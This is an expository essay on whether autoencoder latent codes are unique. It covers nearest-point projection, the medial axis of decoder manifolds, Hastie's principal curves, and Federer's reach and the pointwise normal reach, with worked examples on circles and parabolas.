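# Whether Learned Representations Are Unique, and What Non-Unique Codes Mean for Trusting Them

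## The assumption that each observation has one code

An autoencoder is a pair of functions, usually neural networks. The encoder compresses a long list of numbers into a short one, and the decoder turns the short list back into a long one. Researchers mostly want the short lists, which they call codes, latent representations or simply representations. They can plot a two-number code as a point on a chart, which they can't do with the thousands of pixel values in the original image. Scientists use such charts to form hypotheses about how proteins evolved and to look for unexplored molecular structures, as Hauschultz, Palm and colleagues note in *Is an encoder within reach?* (2022).

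Plotting each photograph or protein as a single dot assumes that each item has one correct position. The encoder assigns each item exactly one position, but several positions may describe the item equally well, and the chart would not show this.

### Encoder, decoder and training loss

An observation is one data point, such as an image, written as a vector x of D numbers. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image has three brightness values per pixel, so D is 12,288. The encoder g maps x to a code z = g(x), a vector of d numbers, where d is usually much smaller than D. The decoder f maps the code back to a vector f(z) of the original length, called the reconstruction. The reconstruction error, ‖f(g(x)) − x‖, is the straight-line distance between x and its reconstruction, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their D numbers.

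Training starts from a collection of observations x₁, …, x_N and adjusts the internal parameters of both networks to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

Σₙ ‖f(g(xₙ)) − xₙ‖²

Training does not specify the codes, so a code is whatever d numbers let the decoder rebuild the observation. Without a limit on the code's length or some other constraint, the two networks could copy the input straight through. They would then have zero error on every possible input but would have captured nothing about the data. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives this as the reason autoencoders need such a constraint.

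### The manifold hypothesis

The usual explanation for why a short code can be enough is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data with many dimensions lie on or near a manifold with far fewer. A manifold is a smooth curve, a smooth surface, or the equivalent in more dimensions. Around any point on it, a few coordinates are enough to specify a position.

Lee (2023), in *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders*, describes a series of pictures of a person whose head turns from left to right. Each picture consists of 3 × 728 × 1280 numbers, nearly 2.8 million, but the angle of the head is enough to identify it. As that angle changes, the pictures trace a curve through a space of nearly 2.8 million dimensions. Most points in that space look nothing like a face. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that images, sounds and text drawn uniformly at random almost never resemble natural ones.

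Measurements also suggest that images vary along far fewer dimensions than the count of numbers used to store them, though the figures are shaky. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that the images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, have between 26 and 43 dimensions, against 150,528 numbers per image. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the common estimators give values that are too low, and that the shortfall grows quickly as the true dimension rises. The ImageNet figures are therefore best read as lower bounds. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be well under one per cent of 150,528.

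Researchers still debate whether the hypothesis is true. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that many image collections better fit a looser version, in which each class of image, such as each handwritten digit, has its own manifold. The hypothesis seems to fail for some data. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Robinson and colleagues tested the vectors that language models assign to words and word fragments before any further processing, and found that these vectors violate the hypothesis.

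The manifold hypothesis rules out very little if the manifold can take any shape. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that for any finite data set, some smooth closed two-dimensional surface reproduces the distances between the data points almost exactly. The hypothesis restricts the data only if it also limits how sharply the manifold can bend and how close separate parts of it can come to each other. These two properties also determine whether codes are unique.

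Uniqueness, however, depends on the decoder's manifold rather than the data's. The decoder manifold is the set of points f(z) in the observation space that the decoder can produce from all possible codes z, and it exists whether or not the data lie near a manifold of their own. The word "manifold" is a little loose here because, as Hauschultz (2022) points out in the dissertation *The Reach of Manifold Learning*, nothing guarantees that a network's outputs form a smooth manifold in the strict mathematical sense. The set might cross itself, for example. A trained decoder rarely reproduces an observation exactly, so most observations lie some distance from the decoder manifold, and the encoder has to assign each of them to a point on it.

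### The best encoder for a fixed decoder

Suppose training has finished with the decoder and only the encoder is still open to change. Each term of the loss then depends on the encoder only through the code it gives to that one observation. So the way to minimise the whole sum is to minimise each term separately, by giving every observation the code whose output lies closest to it:

g_best(x) = argmin over z of ‖x − f(z)‖²

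Here "argmin over z" means a value of z that makes the expression smallest, and any such value is a best code for x. Geometrically, the best encoder finds the point of the decoder manifold closest to each observation and returns that point's code. The map from an observation to its closest point is called the nearest-point projection. Yan, Lai and Liao (2026), in *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, base their error bounds for denoising autoencoders, which learn to recover a clean observation from a noisy one, on this projection.

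The projection yields a point in the observation space, while the encoder yields a code. The point and the code carry the same information only if the decoder is injective, meaning that it never maps two different codes to the same output. If two codes do map to the same output, an observation equal to that output has two best codes, even though it lies exactly on the manifold.

The line from an observation to the closest point on a smooth manifold meets the manifold at a right angle. *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) gives a short argument for the flat case. If the line from the observation x to a candidate point on the manifold is not perpendicular to the manifold, then the manifold cuts into the sphere centered on x that passes through the candidate. Any manifold point inside the sphere is closer to x than the candidate is. The same reasoning works for curved manifolds, with the tangent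 in place of the manifold.

*Geometric Autoencoders* adds three cautions about curved or otherwise irregular decoders:

- A real encoder is a network of limited size and may be unable to compute the projection, so a trained encoder only approximates the best one.
- A closest point may not exist. If the decoder's outputs fill a ball without its boundary, an observation outside the ball can always find a slightly closer output.
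- There may be more than one closest point, as when the outputs form a sphere and the observation sits at its centre.

Better training or a larger network can help with the encoder's limits but not with a tie between closest points, because the tie depends only on the decoder and the observation.

### Why a linear decoder gives one best code

Ties cannot occur with the simplest kind of decoder. Take observations of two numbers, codes of one number, and the decoder f(z) = (z, 2z), whose outputs form a straight line through the origin. For the observation x = (3, 1) the squared error is

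(3 − z)² + (1 − 2z)² = 5(z − 1)² + 5

This is a parabola with a single lowest point at z = 1, so the only best code is 1, and its reconstruction is (1, 2). A different observation would shift the parabola sideways and up or down, but it would still have one lowest point.

The general case works the same way. A linear decoder has the form f(z) = Wz + b, where W is a matrix with D rows and d columns and b is a fixed vector. Suppose W has full rank, so that no column is a combination of the others and different codes always give different outputs. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives one solution,

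z* = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(x − b)

and the full rank of W is what guarantees that the inverse exists. The error vector x − f(z*) is perpendicular to the flat set of outputs, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared error of any other code z is

‖x − f(z)‖² = ‖x − f(z*)‖² + ‖W(z − z*)‖²

The last term is positive unless z equals z*. Every observation therefore has exactly one best code, however far from the manifold it lies.

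Not every decoder has full rank. The decoder f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ + z₂, 2z₁ + 2z₂) uses two code numbers to describe points on a line, where one would be enough, so the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both decode to (1, 2). This kind of non-uniqueness is fairly harmless, because one of the numbers can be dropped.

Principal component analysis meets the condition. It finds the flat subspace closest to a cloud of data points and describes each point by its coordinates in that subspace. The columns of W are perpendicular and have length one, so WᵀW is the identity matrix and the formula simplifies to z* = Wᵀ(x − b). Bengio and colleagues observe that an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder, trained on squared error, learns the same subspace. They also write that a point's code from principal component analysis "uniquely locates its projection on that manifold", which is correct for a flat manifold.

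They add that the manifolds of complex real-world data are probably strongly nonlinear, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. If the straight line in the example bends into a curve, the error as a function of z need no longer be a parabola, and it can have two equally low points. The problem comes from curvature in the set of outputs. Hauschultz writes in the dissertation that a manifold that curves anywhere leaves some points of the surrounding space without a unique projection. Hauschultz and colleagues' claim that the best encoder fails to exist somewhere for any nonlinear decoder is slightly too broad. The decoder f(z) = (z³, 2z³) is nonlinear, yet its outputs fill the same straight line as before and every observation still has one best code.

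### From one code returned to one right code

An encoder is a function, so it returns one code for each observation. Bengio and colleagues define the code as the vector that the encoder computes from an observation, and most later work does the same. This definition is unobjectionable, but it does not rule out other codes that reconstruct the observation equally well. Whether such codes exist depends on the shape of the decoder manifold and the position of the observation.

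Hauschultz calls the uniqueness of codes a "hidden assumption" of scatter plots and cluster analyses of them, and one that nobody had checked. To Hauschultz's knowledge, the dissertation was the first work in representation learning to discuss the risk that codes are not unique. Elsewhere in data science, Laursen and Hobolth had already studied non-unique solutions in a matrix method that cancer researchers apply to genomic data.

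Bengio and colleagues recognized that one observation can have several plausible codes, at least in probabilistic models, which treat the code as an unknown cause of the observation and produce a probability distribution over codes. They warn that this distribution can have many peaks that matter, and that it can't be fed directly to a classifier. In practice, people reduce it to a single vector, such as its average or its most likely value. Their survey then introduces autoencoders as a direct way to get a single vector without computing the distribution. This is considerably more practical, but the vector doesn't show whether another code was also plausible.

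### Four questions about uniqueness

Writers on representations use "unique" for several different properties, and a result about one of them often says nothing about the others.

1. Does an observation have one best code, for a given decoder? The centre of a sphere does not, if the sphere is the decoder manifold, because every point of the sphere is equally close.
2. Do different observations get different codes? Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard Transformer language models different prompts almost surely produce different internal representations.
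3. Are the latent coordinates fixed? Lee notes that one can relabel all the codes by any continuous invertible map, undo the relabelling inside the decoder, and leave every reconstruction as it was.
4. Does a second training run find the same representation? Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in one large sparse autoencoder, a tool for describing a language model's internal activity, reappeared under a different random starting point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that unstable features can still reflect structure that does recur from run to run.

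With the straight-line decoder, each observation has one best code, but different observations can share a code. For example, (3, 1) and (−1, 3) both get the code 1 because they lie on the same perpendicular to the line. The coordinates are not fixed either, since the decoder f(z) = (z/2, z) has exactly the same outputs but doubles every code. *Geometric Autoencoders* includes a proof that all optimal linear autoencoders share one subspace, provided the data have a unique best-fitting subspace. A second successful training run would therefore recover the line, but not necessarily the scale along it.

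Most of what follows concerns whether an observation has one best code. For a curved decoder, the answer depends on where the observation lies.

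## Observations with several nearest points on a curved manifold

Hauschultz and colleagues write Unp(M) for the set of observations with exactly one nearest point on a decoder manifold M. From here on, M is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every converging sequence of its points. A continuous decoder has a closed manifold whenever its codes range over a closed, bounded region, such as a box that includes its edges. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) notes that a nearest point always exists on a closed set, so every observation outside Unp(M) has at least two. If M were not closed, some observations might have no nearest point. Liang (2024), in *On the dimension of k-medial axis for arbitrary closed set*, calls the observations with two or more nearest points the medial axis of M.

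Blum introduced the medial axis in 1967 as a tool for describing and recognising shapes (Durand, Liang and Zhang, 2026, *Dual medial axes in finite-dimensional normed spaces*). He pictured a grass fire lit along the outline of a field and burning inward at a steady speed. The fronts meet on the medial axis. Similarly, an observation with several nearest points lies where fronts from different parts of the decoder manifold would meet.

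The simplest case is the centre of a circle. The decoder f(z) = (cos z, sin z), with codes from 0 up to but not including 2π, traces a circle of radius 1. The observation (0, 0) is at distance 1 from every output, so every code is a best code. Any other observation has just one nearest point, which lies in the same direction from the centre. The medial axis is therefore the single point (0, 0), but near it a small change in the observation can greatly change the best code. The best code for (0.01, 0) is 0, while the best code for (−0.01, 0) is π, which decodes to the opposite side of the circle.

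### The parabola decoder

A circle is unusually symmetric, and a parabola gives a better idea of what ties normally look like. Take the decoder f(z) = (z, z²) and an observation (a, h). The squared error of the code z is

E(z) = (z − a)² + (z² − h)²

Start with observations on the vertical axis, where a = 0. Completing the square gives

E(z) = (z² − (h − ½))² + h − ¼

If h is greater than ½, the bracket is zero at two codes, z = √(h − ½) and z = −√(h − ½). For the observation (0, 1), these are +0.707 and −0.707, which decode to (0.707, 0.5) and (−0.707, 0.5), both at distance √¾ = 0.866. The code 0 decodes to the bottom of the parabola, which is straight below the observation but farther away, at distance 1. If h is ½ or less, the bracket is smallest at z = 0, which is the only best code.

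Off the axis there are no ties. Suppose a is positive. A negative code then always loses to its mirror image, because the squared error of −z exceeds that of z by 4az. So the best code is positive, and it must make the derivative of E zero:

4z² + 2 − 4h = 2a/z

As z grows from zero, the left side rises without limit and the right side falls from infinity towards zero, so they are equal at exactly one z. When a is negative, the same argument works with the signs reversed. So the medial axis of this parabola is the part of the vertical axis above (0, ½).

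The observation (0.01, 1), slightly to the right of (0, 1), has only one best code, about +0.712. The only best code for (−0.01, 1) is about −0.712. Shifting the observation by 0.02 from one to the other therefore moves the best code by about 1.42, or about 70 times as far.

Any tie between different points of a manifold produces a jump like this. Suppose the observation x has two nearest points, y₁ and y₂. If x moves straight towards either one, however slightly, that point becomes its only nearest point. Two observations arbitrarily close to x can therefore have nearest points as far apart as y₁ and y₂. Hastie (1984) used this argument in *Principal Curves and Surfaces*, a thesis on fitting smooth curves through data, to prove that the best code on a curve cannot vary continuously at a tied observation.

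At (0, ½), the end of the medial axis, the only best code is 0, even though points arbitrarily close above it have ties. Some definitions include such endpoints. Birbrair and Denkowski (2017), in *Erratum to: Medial axis and singularities*, describe the central set, a related set made up of the centres of the largest balls that fit outside the manifold. It contains the medial axis and can also contain some of the medial axis's limit points, such as (0, ½) for the parabola.

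A manifold avoids ties only if it is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Erdös cited this as a known fact about closed sets in *Some Remarks on the Measurability of Certain Sets* (1945). Lines, planes and flat filled squares are all convex. A flat ring has no curvature as a surface, but it still produces ties because it isn't convex. The centre of its hole, like the centre of a circle, has many nearest points.

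### Several codes for one point

So far each tie has been between different points of the manifold, with different reconstructions. A decoder that is not injective can also give an observation several best codes for the same nearest point, as in these examples:

- **Repetition.** If the codes of the circle decoder range over all real numbers, then z, z + 2π, z + 4π and so on all have the same output. Every observation has infinitely many best codes.
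- **Self-crossing.** The decoder f(z) = (z² − 1, z³ − z) traces a curve with a loop. The codes 1 and −1 both decode to (0, 0), where the curve crosses itself. The two branches cross at a right angle, so no observation other than (0, 0) itself has that point as its nearest.
- **An ignored dimension.** The decoder f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₁²) makes no use of z₂. Its outputs form the same parabola as before, but each best code is now a whole line of best codes. On a chart of these codes, the vertical position of a dot would mean nothing.

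Repeated codes for the same output are harder to remove than an unused number in the code. Restricting the circle's codes to one turn makes the decoder injective but leaves a break at the point (1, 0). The codes 0.01 and 6.27 are then at opposite ends of the allowed range, although their outputs are only about 0.02 apart. An observation near (1, 0) therefore has distant codes that describe it almost equally well, even if it lies exactly on the manifold.

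Work on the geometry of autoencoders often assumes that such cases don't occur. *Geometric Autoencoders* treats the decoder's inverse as a function on the manifold, which requires an injective decoder. Hauschultz and colleagues write that their theory can be extended to manifolds that cross themselves, but that the algorithms would be much more complicated.

### Why tied points have no volume

In the examples, the observations with several nearest points formed a single point and a ray, neither of which has any area. In general, the set of such observations has zero volume for every closed set, however irregular, where *volume* means area in the plane and its equivalent in higher dimensions.

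The proof has three steps and uses the distance function d(x), which gives the distance from an observation x to the nearest point of M.

First, d cannot change faster than the observation moves. If y is a nearest point to x, then any other observation x′ is at most ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − y‖ from y, by the triangle inequality. So d(x′) is at most d(x) + ‖x′ − x‖. Exchanging x and x′ gives

|d(x′) − d(x)| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖

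*The Geometry of Efficient Nonconvex Sampling* (2026) also uses this argument. By Rademacher's theorem, a function that obeys such a bound is differentiable everywhere except on a set of volume zero.

Next, suppose d is differentiable at an observation x that is not on M. Let y be any nearest point to x, and let u be the direction from x to y, as a vector of length one. Moving x a small distance t towards y reduces d by exactly t. It must fall by at least that much because y is now t closer, and it cannot fall by more because of the bound above. So the slope of d in the direction u is −1. But the bound also limits the gradient ∇d(x) to length one at most, and the only such vector with slope −1 along u is −u itself. This means that

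y = x − d(x)∇d(x)

The right side does not depend on which nearest point y was chosen. A function has only one gradient at a point, so x has only one nearest point.

Finally, an observation on M has itself as its only nearest point. Every observation with several nearest points therefore lies where d is not differentiable, and those places have volume zero. *On an old theorem of Erdös about ambiguous locus* (2020) gives this proof. Erdös's original proof was more directly geometric. He showed that every tied observation has a cone next to it, pointing towards a nearest point, that contains no other ties between points as far apart. Such ties can therefore never fill the space around an observation.

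The converse of the middle step also holds. *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (2026) explains why. Each nearest point has its own rate at which the distance to it changes, and d changes at the lowest of these rates in the direction of movement. If two rates differ, d has a kink. For example, moving a short distance left or right from (0, 1) reduces the distance to the parabola by about 0.82 per unit moved, so the graph of d along that horizontal line has a sharp peak at the axis.

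The theorem is about nearest points, so it doesn't rule out a decoder that ignores one dimension of the code and therefore gives every observation infinitely many best codes. The theorem also depends on measuring error by ordinary straight-line distance, as training on squared error does. Durand and colleagues give a counterexample with a different distance, in which ties fill an open region of the plane. The distance between two points is the largest difference between their coordinates, and M consists of the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The observations (0, 3) and (0.5, 3) are each at distance 3 from both points of M, because the vertical difference is larger than either horizontal one.

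### What volume zero leaves open

The medial axis can be hard to avoid even though it has no volume. Liang proved that in a space of D dimensions it has dimension at most D − 1. For the colour images with D = 12,288, it could have 12,287 dimensions and separate regions of the space like a wall. In the parabola example, an observation that moves gradually from (−0.01, 1) to (0.01, 1) must either cross the medial axis or make a detour below (0, ½). Ties between more points are rarer. An observation with k nearest points in general position (for example, three that aren't on one line or four that aren't in one plane) belongs to a set of dimension at most D − k + 1. Erdös had conjectured that the dimension always equals this bound, but convex sets are a counterexample because they have no ties.

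Zero volume also doesn't always mean zero probability. It does if the data have a probability density over the whole observation space. But under the strict form of the manifold hypothesis, the data lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, which itself has zero volume, so they could in principle lie entirely on the medial axis of a badly placed decoder. Digital images raise the same problem because each brightness takes one of a limited number of values. The possible images therefore form a finite set of points, which has zero volume, and the theorem alone can't rule out a tie at any of them.

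Near-ties are a larger concern for anyone who reads meaning into codes, and they always take up volume if there are any ties between different points. Suppose x has two nearest points, y₁ and y₂, and let x′ be any observation within a distance δ of x. Then

‖x′ − y₁‖ ≤ d(x) + δ ≤ d(x′) + 2δ

and the same holds for y₂. So for every observation in a ball of radius δ around x, both y₁ and y₂ are within 2δ of the smallest possible error. The ball has positive volume however small δ is. Almost all the observations in it have a single nearest point, but the advantage of that point over a distant rival is slight.

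For the observation (0.01, 1), the best code of 0.712 leaves an error of 0.858. The best code on the other arm of the parabola, about −0.702, leaves an error of 0.874, less than 2% larger. At the same height, the errors for the two arms are within 1% of each other for every observation up to about 0.005 from the axis on either side. Whether such a small difference justifies reporting one code over the other depends on how accurately the observation was measured and how well the decoder fits. The manifold's reach is the largest distance within which every observation has only one nearest point on the manifold.

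### Principal curves and Hastie's rule

Statisticians faced this problem long before modern autoencoders. Hastie's thesis introduced principal curves, smooth curves that pass through the middle of a cloud of data. Each point on a principal curve is the average of all the observations that have it as their nearest point. To compute these averages, one has to assign each observation to a single point on the curve, but there is no obvious choice when an observation has several nearest points.

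In the thesis chapter *The Principal Curve and Surface models*, Hastie gives the centre of a circle as an example of an observation with several nearest points, and he chooses the one with the largest parameter value. For a surface, which has two parameters, he takes the largest value of the first and breaks any remaining tie with the largest value of the second. On the parabola, this rule gives the observation (0, 1) the code +0.707, which corresponds to the point on the right. But the decoder f(z) = (−z, z²) has the same outputs, and with it the rule picks the point on the left. The rule gives each observation a single code, and Hastie proved that the resulting function is regular enough for probability theory, but the choice does not depend on which point describes the observation better.

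Hastie called observations with more than one nearest point on a curve "ambiguity points" and proved that they have probability zero when the data have a continuous density and the curve is differentiable with finite length. The proof relies on the fact that a line perpendicular to the curve at a given point contains at most two ambiguity points that have that point as a nearest point, one on each side.

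Hastie's thesis also distinguishes two sources of ambiguity. The curve may bend back too close to another part of itself, or a single bend may be too sharp for the spread of the data, so that observations lie beyond the centre of curvature (the centre of the circle that fits the bend most closely). Hastie suggested considering only curves on which the best code varies continuously wherever data can occur. He points out that if the noise has unlimited range, as Gaussian noise does, only straight lines meet this condition.

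Hastie is slightly wrong to argue that the best code cannot be continuous at a centre of curvature. The argument is that the curve there is nearly an arc of a circle. But the parabola diverges from the circle fast enough that the best code is unique and continuous at (0, ½), the centre of curvature for the bottom of the parabola. The argument does hold for observations beyond the centre.

The belief Hauschultz expressed in 2022, that no one in representation learning had discussed the risk of non-unique codes before, needs qualifying. A principal curve is a learned one-number representation, and in 1984 Hastie described the ambiguity from a curve that wraps around as "unsatisfactory in a summary of a distribution". But Hastie was asking which curves make acceptable summaries, while Hauschultz asked whether people can rely on the codes from a model they have already trained.

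### Ties under an optimal curve

For many distributions, nobody knows whether a principal curve in Hastie's sense exists. *Learning and Design of Principal Curves* (Kégl, Krzyzak and colleagues, 2000) instead defines a principal curve as one with the smallest average squared distance to the data among all curves of at most a given length L. Without the length limit, a curve could wind arbitrarily close to all the data. The paper proves that a principal curve in this sense always exists if the data's average squared distance from the origin is finite.

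An autoencoder with one-number codes does something close to this, and a stronger result about ties holds for these curves. Delattre and Fischer (2022), in *On principal curves with a length constraint*, proved that under an optimal curve, observations with several nearest points have probability zero. The data need not have a density, so the result covers distributions that the volume-zero theorem leaves open. It does require that the observations have a finite average squared length and that the curve is truly optimal for their distribution. They also assume that the data do not all lie on a curve of length L or less, since the error could then be zero.

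The proof starts by assigning each observation to a nearest point on the optimal curve, breaking ties in any way. The average of these nearest points must equal the average of the data. Otherwise, shifting the whole curve by the difference would reduce the average squared error without changing the curve's length, so the curve would not have been optimal. If ties had positive probability, then for some coordinate, breaking them in favour of the largest value would give a different average from breaking them in favour of the smallest. But both averages must equal the average of the data, so ties have probability zero.

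A curve that leaves much of the data tied is in the wrong place, as the parabola illustrates. If all the data were at (0, 1), every observation would be tied, and one could assign them all to (0.707, 0.5). Shifting the parabola left by 0.707 and up by 0.5 would then put it exactly on the data.

A data point can have a unique nearest point on the optimal curve but more than one code, because the curve may cross itself. Kégl and colleagues note that for some distributions every optimal curve does. One example is data spread along a figure of eight of length L, where a curve of the same length can reach zero error only by tracing the figure and passing through its middle twice. Delattre and Fischer's assumption excludes this case. Under it, they prove that an optimal open curve in two dimensions never crosses itself, so the code is also unique with probability one. They have no such proof for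 higher dimensions.

Delattre and Fischer's argument against ties uses few properties specific to curves. It requires that a shifted curve still be an allowed curve, and they remark that it also works for optimal trees of limited total length. It should carry over to a neural decoder whose last step adds a freely trained vector to the output, because changing that vector shifts the whole manifold. But the decoder would have to be optimal when paired with an exact nearest-point encoder, and ordinary training guarantees neither the optimality nor the exact encoder. If the decoder were optimal only for the training set, the argument would rule out ties only among the training observations.

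Even finding the optimal curve exactly would not remove near-ties. Unless that curve is straight, it has tied points, and each has a ball of near-ties around it. If the data have a density that is positive everywhere, as Gaussian data do, some share of the observations will fall in those balls.

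## Reach, the distance within which a unique code is guaranteed

Any decoder manifold that isn't convex has tied observations somewhere, and the reach measures how close to the manifold they come. Federer introduced it in *Curvature Measures* (1959). Every observation closer to the manifold than the reach has exactly one nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its only tied observation is the centre. A manifold without ties has infinite reach.

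Federer also defined the local reach at a point x of a manifold M as the radius of the largest ball around x that contains no tied observations. This radius varies continuously along M, and the reach of M is its infimum, the largest number that no local reach falls below.

Federer had a different use for reach in mind. Thäle (2008), in *50 Years Sets with Positive Reach*, explains that mathematicians had two formulas for the volume of all points within a distance r of a set, one for convex bodies and one for smooth manifolds, and neither implied the other. Federer's theory covers both, for distances r below the reach. For example, the points within r of a circle of radius 1 fill a ring of area 4πr as long as r is at most 1. Beyond that, the hole in the ring has closed and the area is π(1 + r)². A formula like this needs a worst-case limit, but a worst case is less helpful for codes because,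 as Hauschultz points out, most observations beyond the reach still have a single nearest point.

### Tight bends and narrow gaps

A ball with a radius smaller than the reach can roll freely around the manifold. For example, a marble rolling along a bent wire lying on a table gets stuck if a bend is too sharp for it, because it touches the wire on both sides before it gets to the bottom. It also gets stuck where two stretches of wire are too close together, even if both are straight.

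The reach therefore can't exceed the radius of curvature at any bend, which is the radius of the circle that best fits the bend. *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* (2025) derives this limit from the points where perpendiculars from neighbouring parts of the manifold meet. The reach also can't exceed half the width of a gap, because the midpoint of the gap is equally far from both sides. Geometers call such a gap a bottleneck if the segment across it is perpendicular to the manifold at both ends.

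Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, proved that only curvature and bottlenecks limit the reach of a smooth manifold that is bounded and has no edges. *The bottleneck degree of algebraic varieties* (2019) gives the reach as the smaller of two lengths, the smallest radius of curvature and half the width of the narrowest bottleneck. For a circle the two are equal. *Manifolds of positive reach, differentiability, tangent variation, and attaining the reach* (2024) extends the result to sets that need not be smooth manifolds. The 2017 and 2024 papers use "local reach" for the limit set by curvature alone, but Federer meant something else by the term.

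One small part of a manifold can make its reach tiny. Take a circle of radius 10 with a piece missing, so that its two ends are 1 apart. A decoder with one code number could produce this curve if it learned a circle but failed to close it. The curve bends gently everywhere, but the middle of the gap is only 0.5 from each end, so the reach is 0.5. On the far side of the circle, an observation can be almost 10 inside the curve, or any distance outside it, and still have one nearest point. Narrowing the gap to 0.01 would cut the reach to 0.005 without affecting the far side. Hauschultz and colleagues consider the reach too restrictive for this reason and replace it with a quantity defined separately at each point of the manifold.

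### The pointwise normal reach

The line from an observation to its nearest point x on a smooth manifold is perpendicular to the manifold at x. We therefore only need to know how far we can move from x along a perpendicular before another point on the manifold becomes equally close.

Let x and y both be points of the manifold, and let p be the length of the part of y − x that is perpendicular to the manifold at x. Define

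R(x, y) = ‖x − y‖² / (2p)

with R(x, y) infinite if p is zero. This is the radius of a sphere that is tangent to the manifold at x and passes through y. To see why, let n be the vector of length one in the direction of the perpendicular part of y − x. A sphere of radius R that is tangent at x on that side has its centre at x + Rn. It passes through y if

‖y − x − Rn‖² = R²

Expanding the left side gives ‖y − x‖² = 2R n·(y − x), which is the formula above because n·(y − x) equals p. In higher dimensions, other perpendicular directions are possible, but they make n·(y − x) smaller and the sphere larger. So R(x, y) is the radius of the smallest sphere that is tangent at x and passes through y.

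Federer proved that the reach is the infimum of R(x, y) over all pairs of points. This makes it possible to calculate the reach from the manifold and its tangents, without first finding the tied observations. Hauschultz and colleagues keep x fixed and vary only y, which gives the pointwise normal reach:

r_N(x) = infimum over y in M of R(x, y)

On the broken ring, r_N is 10 everywhere except at the two ends, because a circle tangent to the ring at one point and passing through any other is the ring's own circle. At the ends, only the direction in which the curve continues counts as tangent under Federer's general definition, so r_N is 0.5. A calculation based on the decoder's derivative would use the whole tangent line there, giving a value of 10 that would not reflect the gap.

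### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose an observation w lies on a perpendicular to the manifold at x. The theorem guarantees that x is the only point on the manifold nearest to w if the distance from w to x is less than r_N(x).

The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction.

1. Let t be the distance from w to x. If t is zero, w is x itself and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, suppose that some other point y of the manifold is at least as close to w as x is, so that ‖w − y‖ ≤ t.
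2. Let n be the vector of length one that points from x to w, so that w = x + tn. Then ‖w − y‖² = t² − 2t n·(y − x) + ‖y − x‖². Since this is at most t², it follows that ‖y − x‖² ≤ 2t n·(y − x).
3. Because n is perpendicular to the manifold at x, n·(y − x) is at most p, the length of the whole perpendicular part of y − x. So ‖y − x‖² ≤ 2tp.
4. The left side is positive because y is not x, so p is positive too. Dividing by 2p gives R(x, y) ≤ t. But r_N(x) is at most R(x, y), so t is at least r_N(x), which contradicts the assumption that t is less.

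The ball around w that just touches x is smaller than every tangent sphere through another point of the manifold, so it can't contain any of those points.

The theorem guarantees one nearest point, which amounts to one best code only if the decoder is injective.

### Reach values for the parabola

The decoder f(u) = (u, u²) traces a parabola whose tied observations lie on the vertical axis above (0, ½). Let x be the point with code u and y the point with code v. Then

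y − x = (v − u)(1, u + v)

The squared length of this vector is (v − u)²(1 + (u + v)²). The direction perpendicular to the curve at x is (−2u, 1)/√(1 + 4u²), so the perpendicular part has length (v − u)²/√(1 + 4u²). The factor (v − u)² cancels, and

R(x, y) = ½(1 + (u + v)²)√(1 + 4u²)

This is smallest when v = −u, which makes the bracket equal to 1. (At u = 0 that would make y the same point as x, but R approaches the same value as v approaches 0.) So

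r_N = √(1 + 4u²)/2

The local reach is the distance from x to the nearest point on the ray of ties, including its endpoint. The radius of curvature is (1 + 4u²)^(3/2)/2, by the standard formula.

| Code u | Local reach | Pointwise normal reach | Radius of curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.118 | 5.590 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.062 | 35.046 |

The global reach is 0.5, the lowest value in either reach column, and is set by the bend at the bottom of the curve. Farther up, the curve is so nearly straight that its curvature has almost no influence. At u = 1, curvature alone would allow a distance of 5.59, but the mirror-image point (−1, 1) on the other arm limits it to 1.118. The sphere tangent to the curve at (1, 1) and passing through (−1, 1) is centred at (0, 1.5), which is a tied observation.

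The local reach at (1, 1) is lower, at 1, because of the tied observation (0, 1) directly to the left. But the nearest points to (0, 1) are (0.707, 0.5) and (−0.707, 0.5), so that tie doesn't affect observations whose nearest point is (1, 1). An observation 1.05 from (1, 1) along the inward perpendicular, at about (0.06, 1.47), is beyond both the global and the local reach, but the theorem still guarantees that it has a single nearest point.

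Hauschultz proves that the local reach never exceeds the pointwise normal reach, because the local reach has to exclude ties in every direction from x, while the pointwise normal reach considers only perpendicular directions. The local reach at x is also at least the infimum of r_N over all manifold points within 2r_N(x) of x. At (1, 1), these points include the bottom of the parabola, so this lower bound is only 0.5. A refinement in the dissertation replaces r_N(y) with half the distance from x to y where that is larger. This raises the bound to about 0.58, still well below the true local reach of 1.

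### Perpendicular directions that never reach a tie

An observation beyond the pointwise normal reach r_N(x) may still have a unique nearest point, because r_N(x) reflects the worst perpendicular direction at x. Hauschultz proves that on a smooth manifold, r_N(x) is the largest distance that is safe in every perpendicular direction. At (1, 1) on the parabola, the guarantee stops at 1.118 on both sides, even though a point moving outward, down and to the right, never meets a tie.

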